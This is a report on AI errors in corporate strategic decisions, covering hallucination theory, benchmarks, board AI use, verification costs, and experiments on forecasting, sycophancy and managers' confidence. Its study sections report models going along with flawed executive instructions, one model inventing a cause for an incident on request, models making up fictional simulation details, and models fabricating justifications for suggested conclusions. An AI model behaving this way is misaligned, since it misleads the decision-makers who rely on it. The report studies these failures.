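# Generative AI That Makes Errors in Business Decisions: Trust, Accountability and Regulation

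## How generative models err, and how firms use them in decisions

A generative model is an AI system that produces text or other content in response to a request. The most important ones in business are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Firms use them to summarise documents, draft plans, compare strategic options and prepare papers for boards of directors. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact and worded no differently from the true statements around them.

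A mistake in a routine e-mail is easy to correct, but strategic decisions, such as acquiring a company, entering a market or replacing a chief executive, set a firm's direction and are hard to reverse. If a firm buys a competitor because of a false market figure generated by a model, it has already spent the money, and shareholders or a court may ask who should have noticed the error. Whether the firm was right to use the model, who must answer for the result and who bears the loss are questions of ethics and law. The answers depend on why the errors occur, how common they are and what managers do with the output.

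### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a probability distribution over text. In pretraining, the first stage of development, the developer adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection of documents. To write a reply, the software picks one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, following the probabilities the model assigns given all the text so far. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Many products add a web search or a company's own files, which gives the model better material, but the model still composes its reply in the same way.

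Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why language models can write well and still get facts wrong. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that did not see a date often enough to retain it can only produce something in the right format. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, always in the requested format.

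Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model straight out of pretraining,

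error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with real frequencies at that threshold. For a birthday the middle term is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates. The last term is usually small too, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities, and training tends to find such easy improvements. What remains is the sorting error. Where a model cannot tell true from false, it will write falsehoods.

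How many errors a model makes depends on how rare the facts are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, and later work extended it to models that can also reply "I don't know". The minimum is roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Many of the facts a strategy paper needs are this rare, such as a private competitor's revenue or the terms of a local licence.

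Hallucination is not inevitable, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. After pretraining, developers refine their models in post-training, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods survive this stage because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average (0.1 points) than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer that tunes its models to rank higher on such benchmarks is therefore training them to present guesses as answers.

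Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The claim about scoring has weaker support than the pretraining result, because it is an inference from incentives rather than a theorem. Three of the paper's four authors also work at OpenAI, which has some interest in tracing the problem to benchmarks that the whole industry shares.

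### How often current models err

One benchmark already scores models roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Right answers earn points, wrong answers lose points, and refusals carry no penalty. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model answers wrongly instead of refusing when it lacks the correct answer, not the share of all its answers that are false.

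At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1's hallucination rate at 72.6% on the benchmark's earlier question set.

The net scores are 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 for Fable 5.1. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, then out of 100 questions Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or half answered. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. A manager who checks every answer may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets nine more right, but its 17 additional wrong answers matter more to a manager who checks none.

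Newer models sometimes have higher hallucination rates than their predecessors. The rate for Fable 5.1 was nine points higher than for Fable 5 because it attempted more questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored better overall than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. As the theory of Kalai and colleagues would suggest, a model can know more without being better at declining to answer when it is uncertain.

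Vectara, an AI company, gives each model on its leaderboard an article to summarise and measures whether the summary is faithful to it. This task is closer to a director's use of AI on a board paper than a quiz on obscure facts is. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of finished legal work, with 120 tasks, in which a document that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. To judge how far to trust a model, a firm needs a test that resembles its own use, because a score for recalling facts does not measure how faithfully a model summarises.

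### Four ways an answer can mislead

These benchmarks detect false factual claims, but business advice can be wrong even when every fact in it is correct. Suppose a German maker of kitchen equipment asks a model about expanding into Poland.

The model may invent facts or sources. For example, it may put the Polish market at €900 million and cite a trade association study that does not exist. This is hallucination in the ordinary sense, and it is the easiest error to find because anyone who looks for the study won't find it.

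A wrong framing is harder to notice. If a firm asks whether to enter Poland by acquisition or by opening a subsidiary, the model may compare the two competently without mentioning that the firm could sell through a distributor or stay out. Vague requests can cause similar errors. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives the example of a manager who wants to reuse the strategy that worked "during the economic crisis". That could mean 2008 or 2020, and a model that picks one without asking may write a coherent plan for the wrong crisis. In the paper's experiment, a model detected ambiguities in a business problem, people resolved them, and the model then gave its advice. The advice improved at the strategic, tactical and operational levels, and it improved most in keeping to the constraints the manager had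 set.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or do what they seem to want. If a chief executive writes that Poland is obviously the right next market and asks for an assessment, the reply may list the reasons in favour and say little about those against. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, by giving models flawed instructions from a fictional manager. The study as a whole used 30 scenarios and four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some models challenged the faulty premise, while others tended to comply. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the finding that models differ in sycophancy is still useful to buyers because accuracy scores do not show it.

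Finally, a model may favour certain advice regardless of the circumstances. It might recommend a local partnership to the kitchen-equipment maker, but also to a software firm and a bank that need different advice. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers. A single firm rarely has reason to do this, but researchers have begun to measure the bias in strategic advice. Competitors that consult the same few models may also all receive the same recommendation.

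The usual safeguard is verification, which means checking an output against a source independent of the model before acting on it. Looking up the references would expose the imaginary trade study, but not the missing distributor option, the flattering assessment or the habitual partnership, because the references in those cases may be sound.

### What executives and boards do with the output

Reliance means acting on a model's output, whether or not one trusts it. A director who distrusts AI summaries but reads nothing else before a vote still relies entirely on the summary. Trust is belief in the output, and it is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right. A manager with calibrated trust would accept a model's explanation of how leasing works more readily than its figure for a small competitor's debt. Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong.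 Experiments with managers have tested for overreliance directly, while surveys mostly record use and trust without showing whether either is warranted.

The best data on use come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped to recruit most of the respondents, who are mainly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers. In a typical week, 28% did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was 1.5 hours. Chief executives used it more than finance chiefs. Use was also growing fast. In the British part of the survey, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. The question covered all kinds of AI, used for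 any purpose, so strategic work can account for only part of the reported time.

Surveys that ask directly about strategy give higher figures. *Inside the C-Suite* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026) surveyed 500 top executives in August and September 2025 about decisions such as acquisitions and market entry. It found that 17% used AI actively in such decisions, 42% used it selectively and 31% were experimenting. "AI" here included older forecasting software as well as generative models. In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 chief executives across 33 geographies, conducted from February to April 2026, 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. However, executives can be comfortable with making such decisions without ever having made one.

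The most striking figures come from the weakest evidence. Confluent, a software company, surveyed 200 British business leaders. According to Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI*, 62% said they used AI for most of their decisions, and 46% said they relied on it more than on colleagues' advice. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.4 hours a week of AI use that Yotzov and colleagues found for British executives, unless most of those decisions were small or the consultations very short. Confluent, IBM and Capgemini all sell AI-related products or services. The lower figures from the central-bank panels deserve more weight because central banks have no such commercial interest.

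Capgemini Research Institute found that only 1% of executives simply follow AI when it contradicts their judgement. Another 56% go back to the AI, either to explain their own reasoning and work towards a better answer or to have it run the analysis again. The rest discuss the matter with their team or override the recommendation. Going back to the AI does not verify its answer, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. A sycophantic model may also switch to the executive's view as soon as the executive explains it. Among the executives, 52% listed difficulty in verifying AI output as a concern, and only 25% said their organisation had systems for validating, explaining and reviewing it.

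Company directors use AI widely for board work, with little supervision. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which drew 531 responses from governance professionals and closed on 1 June, 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, most commonly ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Among directors who used AI, 54% had it summarise board papers and other documents, and 33% used it to anticipate questions and prepare answers. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports on a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Only 6% had a formal policy written for the board.

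Companies often do not know whether their directors use AI for board work. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April, surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the public-company respondents who answered the question, 71% were unsure whether their directors had used AI for meetings. Only 8% reported any expectation that someone would review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. Only 14% of OnBoard's respondents named unreliable output as a harm to their board, but this may understate the problem, because boards that seldom check AI output will miss many of its errors.

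Summaries and drafts are still more common uses of AI than strategic analysis. In Norway, NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* found that 40% of directors used AI to read ahead and summarise papers, and 19% used it for scenario planning. But a summary also shapes a decision, because directors cannot question a risk that it leaves out. Some boards go further and ask AI for objections. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company who has it argue against every deal. This is a sensible way to counter sycophancy, because the user asks for disagreement and loses little if an objection is weak.

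### Who answers, and when checking pays

Accountability means having to explain a decision and face its consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. A chief executive who loses their job over a failed acquisition has been held accountable for it, but may owe nobody any money. A company may be liable for an employee's mistake even when no manager did anything wrong. A model cannot be accountable or, as the law stands, liable. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, nevertheless gave an AI system a vote on its board. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and the system remains on the board as a pilot. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law".

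So people and companies answer for the errors, and they need some idea of how many to expect. Low error rates can mislead here, because a report contains many claims. Suppose that each of 40 claims has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. Hence

chance of at least one falsehood = 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

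Bringing that chance down to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13% per claim, or one in 780. A check that caught 80% of the false claims would leave a rate of 0.4% per claim and a 15% chance that at least one falsehood remained. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. If one wrong growth rate feeds a dozen figures, errors cluster, so more reports have no errors and the faulty ones have more. Without the check, the average is 0.8 false claims per report whether or not errors cluster.

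Most false claims do no harm, so it would be wasteful to verify all of them to the same standard. Checking is worth its price when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance of an error that matters, q the chance that the check catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it and c the cost of the check. Take an acquisition paper with a 5% chance of a serious error, a check that catches 80% of such errors, a loss of €2 million and a cost of €10,000. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × €2 million = €80,000, eight times the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, the check would still pay if the chance of error were only 0.7%, or if the loss at stake were €260,000. For strategic decisions, then, the cost of checking is rarely a good excuse for skipping it.

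The catch rate, q, is the most doubtful term. A rate of 80% is plausible for invented sources, which a junior analyst can look up. If the error is a badly framed question, the same check might catch only one in twenty, which would reduce the expected benefit to €5,000, less than the check costs. The firm would do better to spend the money on having someone who has not seen the model's answer write down the options.

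Even a careful firm will stop checking at some point. After the first check, a 1% chance of serious error remains. A second, independent check of the same quality would reduce the expected loss by €16,000, which is more than its €10,000 cost. A third would reduce it by only €3,200, so the firm would be right to stop after two and accept a 0.2% chance of losing €2 million. The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the check would also suffer the loss. If a consultancy would pay the €10,000 but its client would lose the €2 million, the consultancy has little financial reason to check, apart from its reputation, unless a contract or liability rule gives it one.

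## How well models judge strategic options: a start-up forecasting contest

Checking a board paper's sources can show that its facts are right, but not that its recommendation is sound. To test a model's judgement, researchers need questions whose answers are unknown when the model replies but can be checked soon afterwards. Acquisitions and market entries rarely provide such questions, because they may take years to succeed or fail.

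Early studies compared models' judgements with those of experts. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), Doshi and colleagues had language models compare 60 start-up business models in pairs, then do the same with 60 real plans from an American university's start-up competition. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports that single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but that combining them produced rankings similar to those of human experts. The research dates from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, and it did not establish whether the experts were right.

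### Thirty ventures with unknown results

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where the public pledges money to projects before a deadline, so results are known within weeks. They collected all predictions for thirty American technology projects between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before they knew how much each would raise. The projects launched after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results.

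GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, and everyone judged the projects from these summaries. The summaries described the product, team and risks but left out names and the money raised so far. Nineteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words, then named the project that would raise more. A project's number of wins determined its place in the model's ranking.

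The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBA training. Each manager made three comparisons, so their joint ranking measures the group's judgment rather than any one manager's. The investors ranked all thirty projects on paper, on camera and without technology.

The main measure of accuracy was Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place, and n is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. The researchers also counted how many pairs each ranking put in the right order, and how much money an evaluator's top five projects raised as a share of what the true top five raised.

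| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

In a ranking of thirty projects, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about six places, compared with nine for the best investor and twelve for a random order. (The paper's introduction gives the share of pairs the best investor ranked correctly as roughly 60%, but the 67% in its results fits the correlation better.) Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The average over all 19 models was 0.51, slightly better than the best investor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the lowest-scoring models.

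Gemini's lead over the managers is solid, but its lead over the best investor is less certain. If Gemini and that investor were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top result among many is usually partly luck. The researchers therefore ran the models again on 26 new projects. Correlations were slightly lower, and the models' ranking was partly the same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models still among the strongest.

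The money column depends heavily on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised $911,000, or 69% of the total for all thirty. Anyone with both in their top five captured at least 78% of the top-five money, and anyone who missed one captured at most two-thirds. The managers had both in their top five, although their overall ranking was statistically no better than chance. Someone investing money would have done better following the managers than following the best investor.

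The contest covered one outcome, pledges, for thirty ventures in one country. Pledges show what the public likes, not whether a company will deliver its product or make a profit. The success of an acquisition also depends on how competitors respond and how well the buyer integrates the new business. Csaszar and colleagues think the contest most closely resembles early screening, such as a first look at a list of acquisition candidates. Developers have since replaced the contest's leading models, but newer models do not always have better strategic judgement.

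### The same models with a budget to spend

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery company for up to eight years. An established product brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales drop around the fourth year. A newer technology could replace it, but only after several years of research spending that might not succeed. They changed all the names so that models could not recall published advice on the game. Each model's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

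In the simulation, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did so well on the Kickstarter projects, scored below the average of 249 MBA students. Lighter or older models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above it. The newer models earned good profits from the old product but neglected the new one. In one run, GPT-5 recommended pausing all research into the new technology because of its long lead times. When the researchers told the models to emphasise that technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini overspent on it and often lost its simulated job.

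The students were a demanding benchmark because they were taking a course on this kind of dilemma. The equal weights also matter, since a company that cared only about profit would have rated GPT-5 more highly. All of these models now have successors, but the reversal still shows the risk of choosing a model based on one test. Picking the more appealing of two products takes a single judgement about public taste, whereas the battery company has to choose a series of investments that fit together.

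### Fashionable advice

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked for habits in the advice itself. They put seven choices to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and a version of GPT-5 outside the ChatGPT product. A firm could:

- explore new markets or exploit existing ones
- centralise or decentralise
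- put the short term or the long term first
- compete or collaborate
- innovate radically or incrementally
- offer something distinctive or compete on cost
- automate work or use technology to help employees do it

Each model answered 50 times. On most of the choices, nearly all the models leaned the same way, for example towards distinctive products, helping employees and the long term. The models split only on the choice between exploring and exploiting.

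The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. They asked for pros and cons, promised rewards and reversed the order of the options. On distinctiveness and helping employees, the share of fashionable answers fell by less than 2%. On the other five choices, answers shifted by 22% on average, but mostly because of the order of the options, which has nothing to do with strategy. In another 15,000 trials, the researchers described the company, for example as a technology start-up, a bank or a traditional construction firm. The answers shifted by only 11% on average, sometimes towards the fashionable option and sometimes away from it.

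These results do not prove that the advice was bad, because nobody knows the right answer to such an abstract choice. It need not be an even split, since most firms may do well to think long term. The weak response to context is more worrying, because a discount supermarket and a luxury watchmaker should not get the same advice on price. When ChatGPT could avoid choosing, it frequently recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because low costs and distinctive products require different capabilities and a firm that pursues both may achieve neither.

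Their findings are also hard to reconcile with the battery simulation. In the abstract, the models almost always put the long term first, but GPT-5 cut long-term research once it had a budget and current profits to protect. A model's general preferences are therefore a poor predictor of what it will recommend in a particular case.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the fashionable answers to the training text, where articles about innovation far outnumber articles about efficient supply chains. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that both the strengths and weaknesses of language models come from their sensitivity to how frequent things are in their training data. This sensitivity may have helped in the venture contest. A model trained on a great deal of public writing may be good at guessing what the public will pay for, and the outcome being forecast was popularity on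 Kickstarter. In strategy, popularity can be a drawback, because a firm that does what its competitors do gains no advantage over them.

### Vague requests and flawed orders

Models also have to notice when a manager's question is unclear or mistaken. In the experiment by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, each task contained three of four kinds of ambiguity (missing context, imprecise terms, contradictory information and unclear wording), and the models had to name the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92%, GPT-5.1 88% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83%. Picking three of the four kinds at random would give 75%, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

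Gemini then wrote the recommendations, and Claude graded them from 1 to 5. Once experts had clarified the tasks, the grade for respecting the manager's constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5, but the grade for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change significantly. Plans based on guesses about what the firm wanted looked as ready to carry out as plans based on what it actually wanted, so managers cannot assume that a vague question will produce a noticeably vague plan.

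The test of sycophancy was much smaller, with one scenario for each of three kinds of flawed instruction. In one, a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide would count as widely adopted once it had 100 users. Claude objected to this target, while Gemini, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek accepted it. Another instruction was to move half of a company's bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. Claude and Gemini objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek complied. The third was to invent a cause for an incident, and every model except DeepSeek refused.

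Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most willing to object here but was among the weakest models in the venture contest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best forecaster, accepted the bad target. Twelve replies are too few to establish a ranking, but a firm that chose its model by forecasting accuracy alone could end up with one that goes along with a chief executive's mistakes.

### Asking several times, or several models

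A firm that distrusts a single answer can collect several and combine them. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are shared. Suppose that each answer's error has one part common to all the answers, with variance S, and one independent part, with variance I. If both parts average zero, the average of n answers has

expected squared error = S + I/n

If shared bias contributes S = 4 to the expected squared error and inconsistency contributes I = 12, the error is 16 for one answer and 5.2 for the average of ten. No number of answers brings it below 4, because averaging reduces the error from inconsistency but not the error from shared bias. This would explain why the erratic evaluations that Doshi and colleagues collected improved so much when combined. It also means that a firm worried about fashionable advice gains little by asking seven models that all lean the same way.

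In the venture contest, combining rankings rarely helped. The combined ranking of the three best models scored about 0.69, below Gemini's 0.74 alone. Combining Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's raised the score to 0.77, but the gain was too small to rule out chance. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the score to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people make a better forecaster's output worse by adjusting it. But they combined finished rankings and did not test what happens when managers work with a model's advice.

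Their advice to pick the single best model also relies on hindsight. Before the campaigns closed, nobody knew that Gemini would win, and a firm that chose one of the 19 models at random could expect a score of 0.51. A firm with no record of its models' past accuracy may still want to combine several good ones to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

Other forecasting research has found more value in combining models. According to Csaszar and colleagues, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that the combined predictions of several language models rivalled those of a human crowd. But besides predicting events, a firm setting its strategy must decide which options to consider and what it wants to achieve.

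### A board made up of chatbots

Researchers at the Wharton School and INSEAD had AI play an entire board. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes how several AI agents discussed a business case, following normal board procedure and using a shared memory. Six boards of human executives discussed the same case. According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, participation and the chair's performance.

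The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. The assessors found that the human boards repeated the same discussions without making progress and made little use of their board papers, while the AI board cited figures from the papers and agreed on clear next steps. The AI board did worse on trust, empathy and the informal side of board work.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can run an orderly discussion, but weak evidence that it makes better decisions. The assessors judged how the boards reached and presented their decisions, and no later result showed which decision would have worked. Only one AI board took part, and some of the assessors were themselves AI systems, which may prefer AI-written text. The experiment took place in 2025 or earlier, so newer models have probably replaced the one it used.

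Valery Yakubovich, who led the Wharton side, told Stern that "as soon as one mistake is made, it escalates". That risk is greater when the same model plays every director, because a false figure from one agent is likely to seem plausible to the others.

### Why a good ranking can come with invented facts

Csaszar and colleagues scored only the models' choices. Each model also wrote 870 analyses, roughly 260,000 words in total, but their accuracy did not affect its score. A model can therefore do very well in such a contest and still hallucinate.

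One reason is that a choice between two options can be right despite many small errors. Suppose a model scores one venture at 70 points and another at 50, then invents a patent that adds 10 points to the weaker one. The stronger venture still wins, 70 to 60, but the false patent could do damage in a board paper. At the 2% error rate per claim in the earlier example, about 18% of analyses with ten claims each would contain at least one false claim. The same model could still put 79% of pairs in the right order.

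The contest also gave the models the facts they needed. If a manager asks about private competitors without supplying documents, the model has to rely on what it retained from training, which is when hallucinations are most common. Judging and remembering seem to be partly separate abilities, though the evidence from only 19 models is weak. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' forecasting accuracy, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, accounted for only 4%.

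Allen and McDonald renamed the simulation "EnergyCo", a name they had invented. To check that models would not recognise it, they asked six of them to explain the "EnergyCo" simulation and how to win it. Two answered that they did not know it, and four described a simulation that does not exist. Three of the six (o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) had beaten the MBA students' average in the real simulation, so at least one of those three made up its description.

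Csaszar and colleagues argue that written analyses make AI forecasts easier to examine than a manager's gut feeling. A firm can check the claims in an analysis, but the model may not have based its choice on them. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models made up justifications for conclusions users had suggested. A firm could reasonably use a model's ranking to decide which ten of fifty acquisition candidates to study first. Even if the ranking is good, someone should check any figure from the model's analysis before it goes into a board paper.

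## What AI help does to managers' judgement: a trial with 976 managers

In the start-up contest, people and models judged the ventures separately. In a firm, a manager usually asks a model for help, reads the reply and then decides, so the outcome also depends on how the reply affects the manager. The reply may improve the manager's plan, or it may only make the manager more confident in it. An experiment can distinguish these effects by measuring both the plan's quality and the manager's confidence before and after the help.

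*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2024 with 976 managers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had a degree. On average they had eight years of work experience and four years of management experience, so few of them can have been executives who decide on acquisitions.

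### A plan to halve restaurant food waste

The managers had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager first watched a three-minute video on how to explain why a strategy should create value, then wrote a first version alone, in at least 250 words. They estimated the plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. Afterwards they revised the plan and gave both figures again.

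For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups. One group worked alone, another could chat with OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, and the third used Aristotle, a system the researchers had built for strategy work. The trial used three of Aristotle's ten AI agents. One read each request and sent it either to an agent that proposed theories of how the venture would create value or to one that explained and coached. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, and both AI groups saw the same chat window, labelled "Aristotle", so any difference between those two groups comes from the design of the system.

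Two experts rated all 1,952 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from. Two newer AI models also rated the plans. The table shows how much more each AI group's figures changed than those of managers who worked alone.

| Measure | General AI | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points (borderline) | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
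| Quality according to experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | no clear change (−0.03) |
| Chance of success according to experts | +6.2 points | no clear change (−0.9) |
| Quality according to AI models (1 to 5) | +0.10 | no clear change (+0.04) |

General AI improved the plans only slightly, by 0.26 points, or about 6% of the distance between the lowest and highest rating. The multi-agent system did not improve them on average. In another version of the abstract, in Bocconi University's repository, Camuffo and colleagues write that neither kind of AI raised quality. The published results contradict this for general AI, and they deserve more weight because they come with the full tables.

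Managers' confidence rose by almost the same amount in both AI groups, although only one group's plans improved, so a board could not have used the rise to tell which tool had helped. Among individual managers, too, the change in their own estimate of success was only weakly related to the change in the experts' rating of quality. The correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

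AI may have prevented doubt more than it increased confidence, and some of that doubt may have been useful. Average confidence across all the managers hardly changed, from 5.31 before the revision to 5.26 after it. If both AI groups gained about 0.2 points relative to the managers who worked alone, those managers must have become a little less sure of their plans while the AI users stayed about as confident as before.

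The quality ratings are rough. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, human and AI raters scored only 0.10 when they had to give the same mark, and 0.23 when they only had to place a plan in the same third. The researchers also deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by choosing a fairly simple problem and removing seven of its ten agents. The missing agents might explain Aristotle's failure, but the simple problem cannot fully explain it, since general AI improved plans for the same problem.

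### Experienced managers and managers with doctorates

Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of management experience, the multi-agent system raised experts' ratings of the managers' plans by 0.42 points. Camuffo and colleagues describe this in their abstract as an improvement "without confidence inflation", but their table shows that these managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points, more than the average for everyone who used the system. Some extra confidence was justified because their plans also improved, but nobody can say whether 0.39 points was the right amount. The managers' answers to a questionnaire about deferring to automated systems showed no clear change.

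The 113 managers with doctorates raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points when they used the multi-agent system, but experts saw no clear improvement in their plans. The researchers suspect an "expertise trap", in which the system's causal language sounds familiar to highly educated people and persuades them too easily. But with so few people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.3 quality points to a gain of 0.6, which would be larger than the experienced managers' gain.

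The chat records give the suspicion some support. Of the doctorate holders using the multi-agent system, 64% sent a single request, compared with 34% of those using general AI. They were also more likely to hand over the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked the system to assess or refine what they had written. People chose how to use the system, so these records cannot prove that refining a plan works better than delegating it. Firms could still try having managers use the system to refine their own plans, because changing how managers use a system is easier than giving them more experience.

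Every manager in the trial wrote a complete plan before seeing any AI output, so the trial tested AI as an aid to revision. At work, people often don't write a complete plan first. Someone who starts from a model's draft has no version of their own to compare it with and may defer to it more.

### Three minutes to judge a venture

Managers often turn to AI because they are short of time. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested whether it helps them predict which of two ventures will succeed. The 348 participants, also from Prolific, had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched two Kickstarter pitches from 2023, one for a water-filter bottle and one for a device that charges and stores phones at a power socket. They then listed the pros and cons of each and picked the one they thought more likely to succeed. The bottle had reached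 its funding goal, been delivered on time and gone on sale in shops, while the charging device had done none of these.

About half of the participants had three minutes per venture, and the rest had as long as they liked. Within each of these groups, some could question a GPT-4o chatbot that had transcripts of the pitches and instructions to use nothing else. The share who picked the bottle was:

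| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per venture | 54% | 65% |

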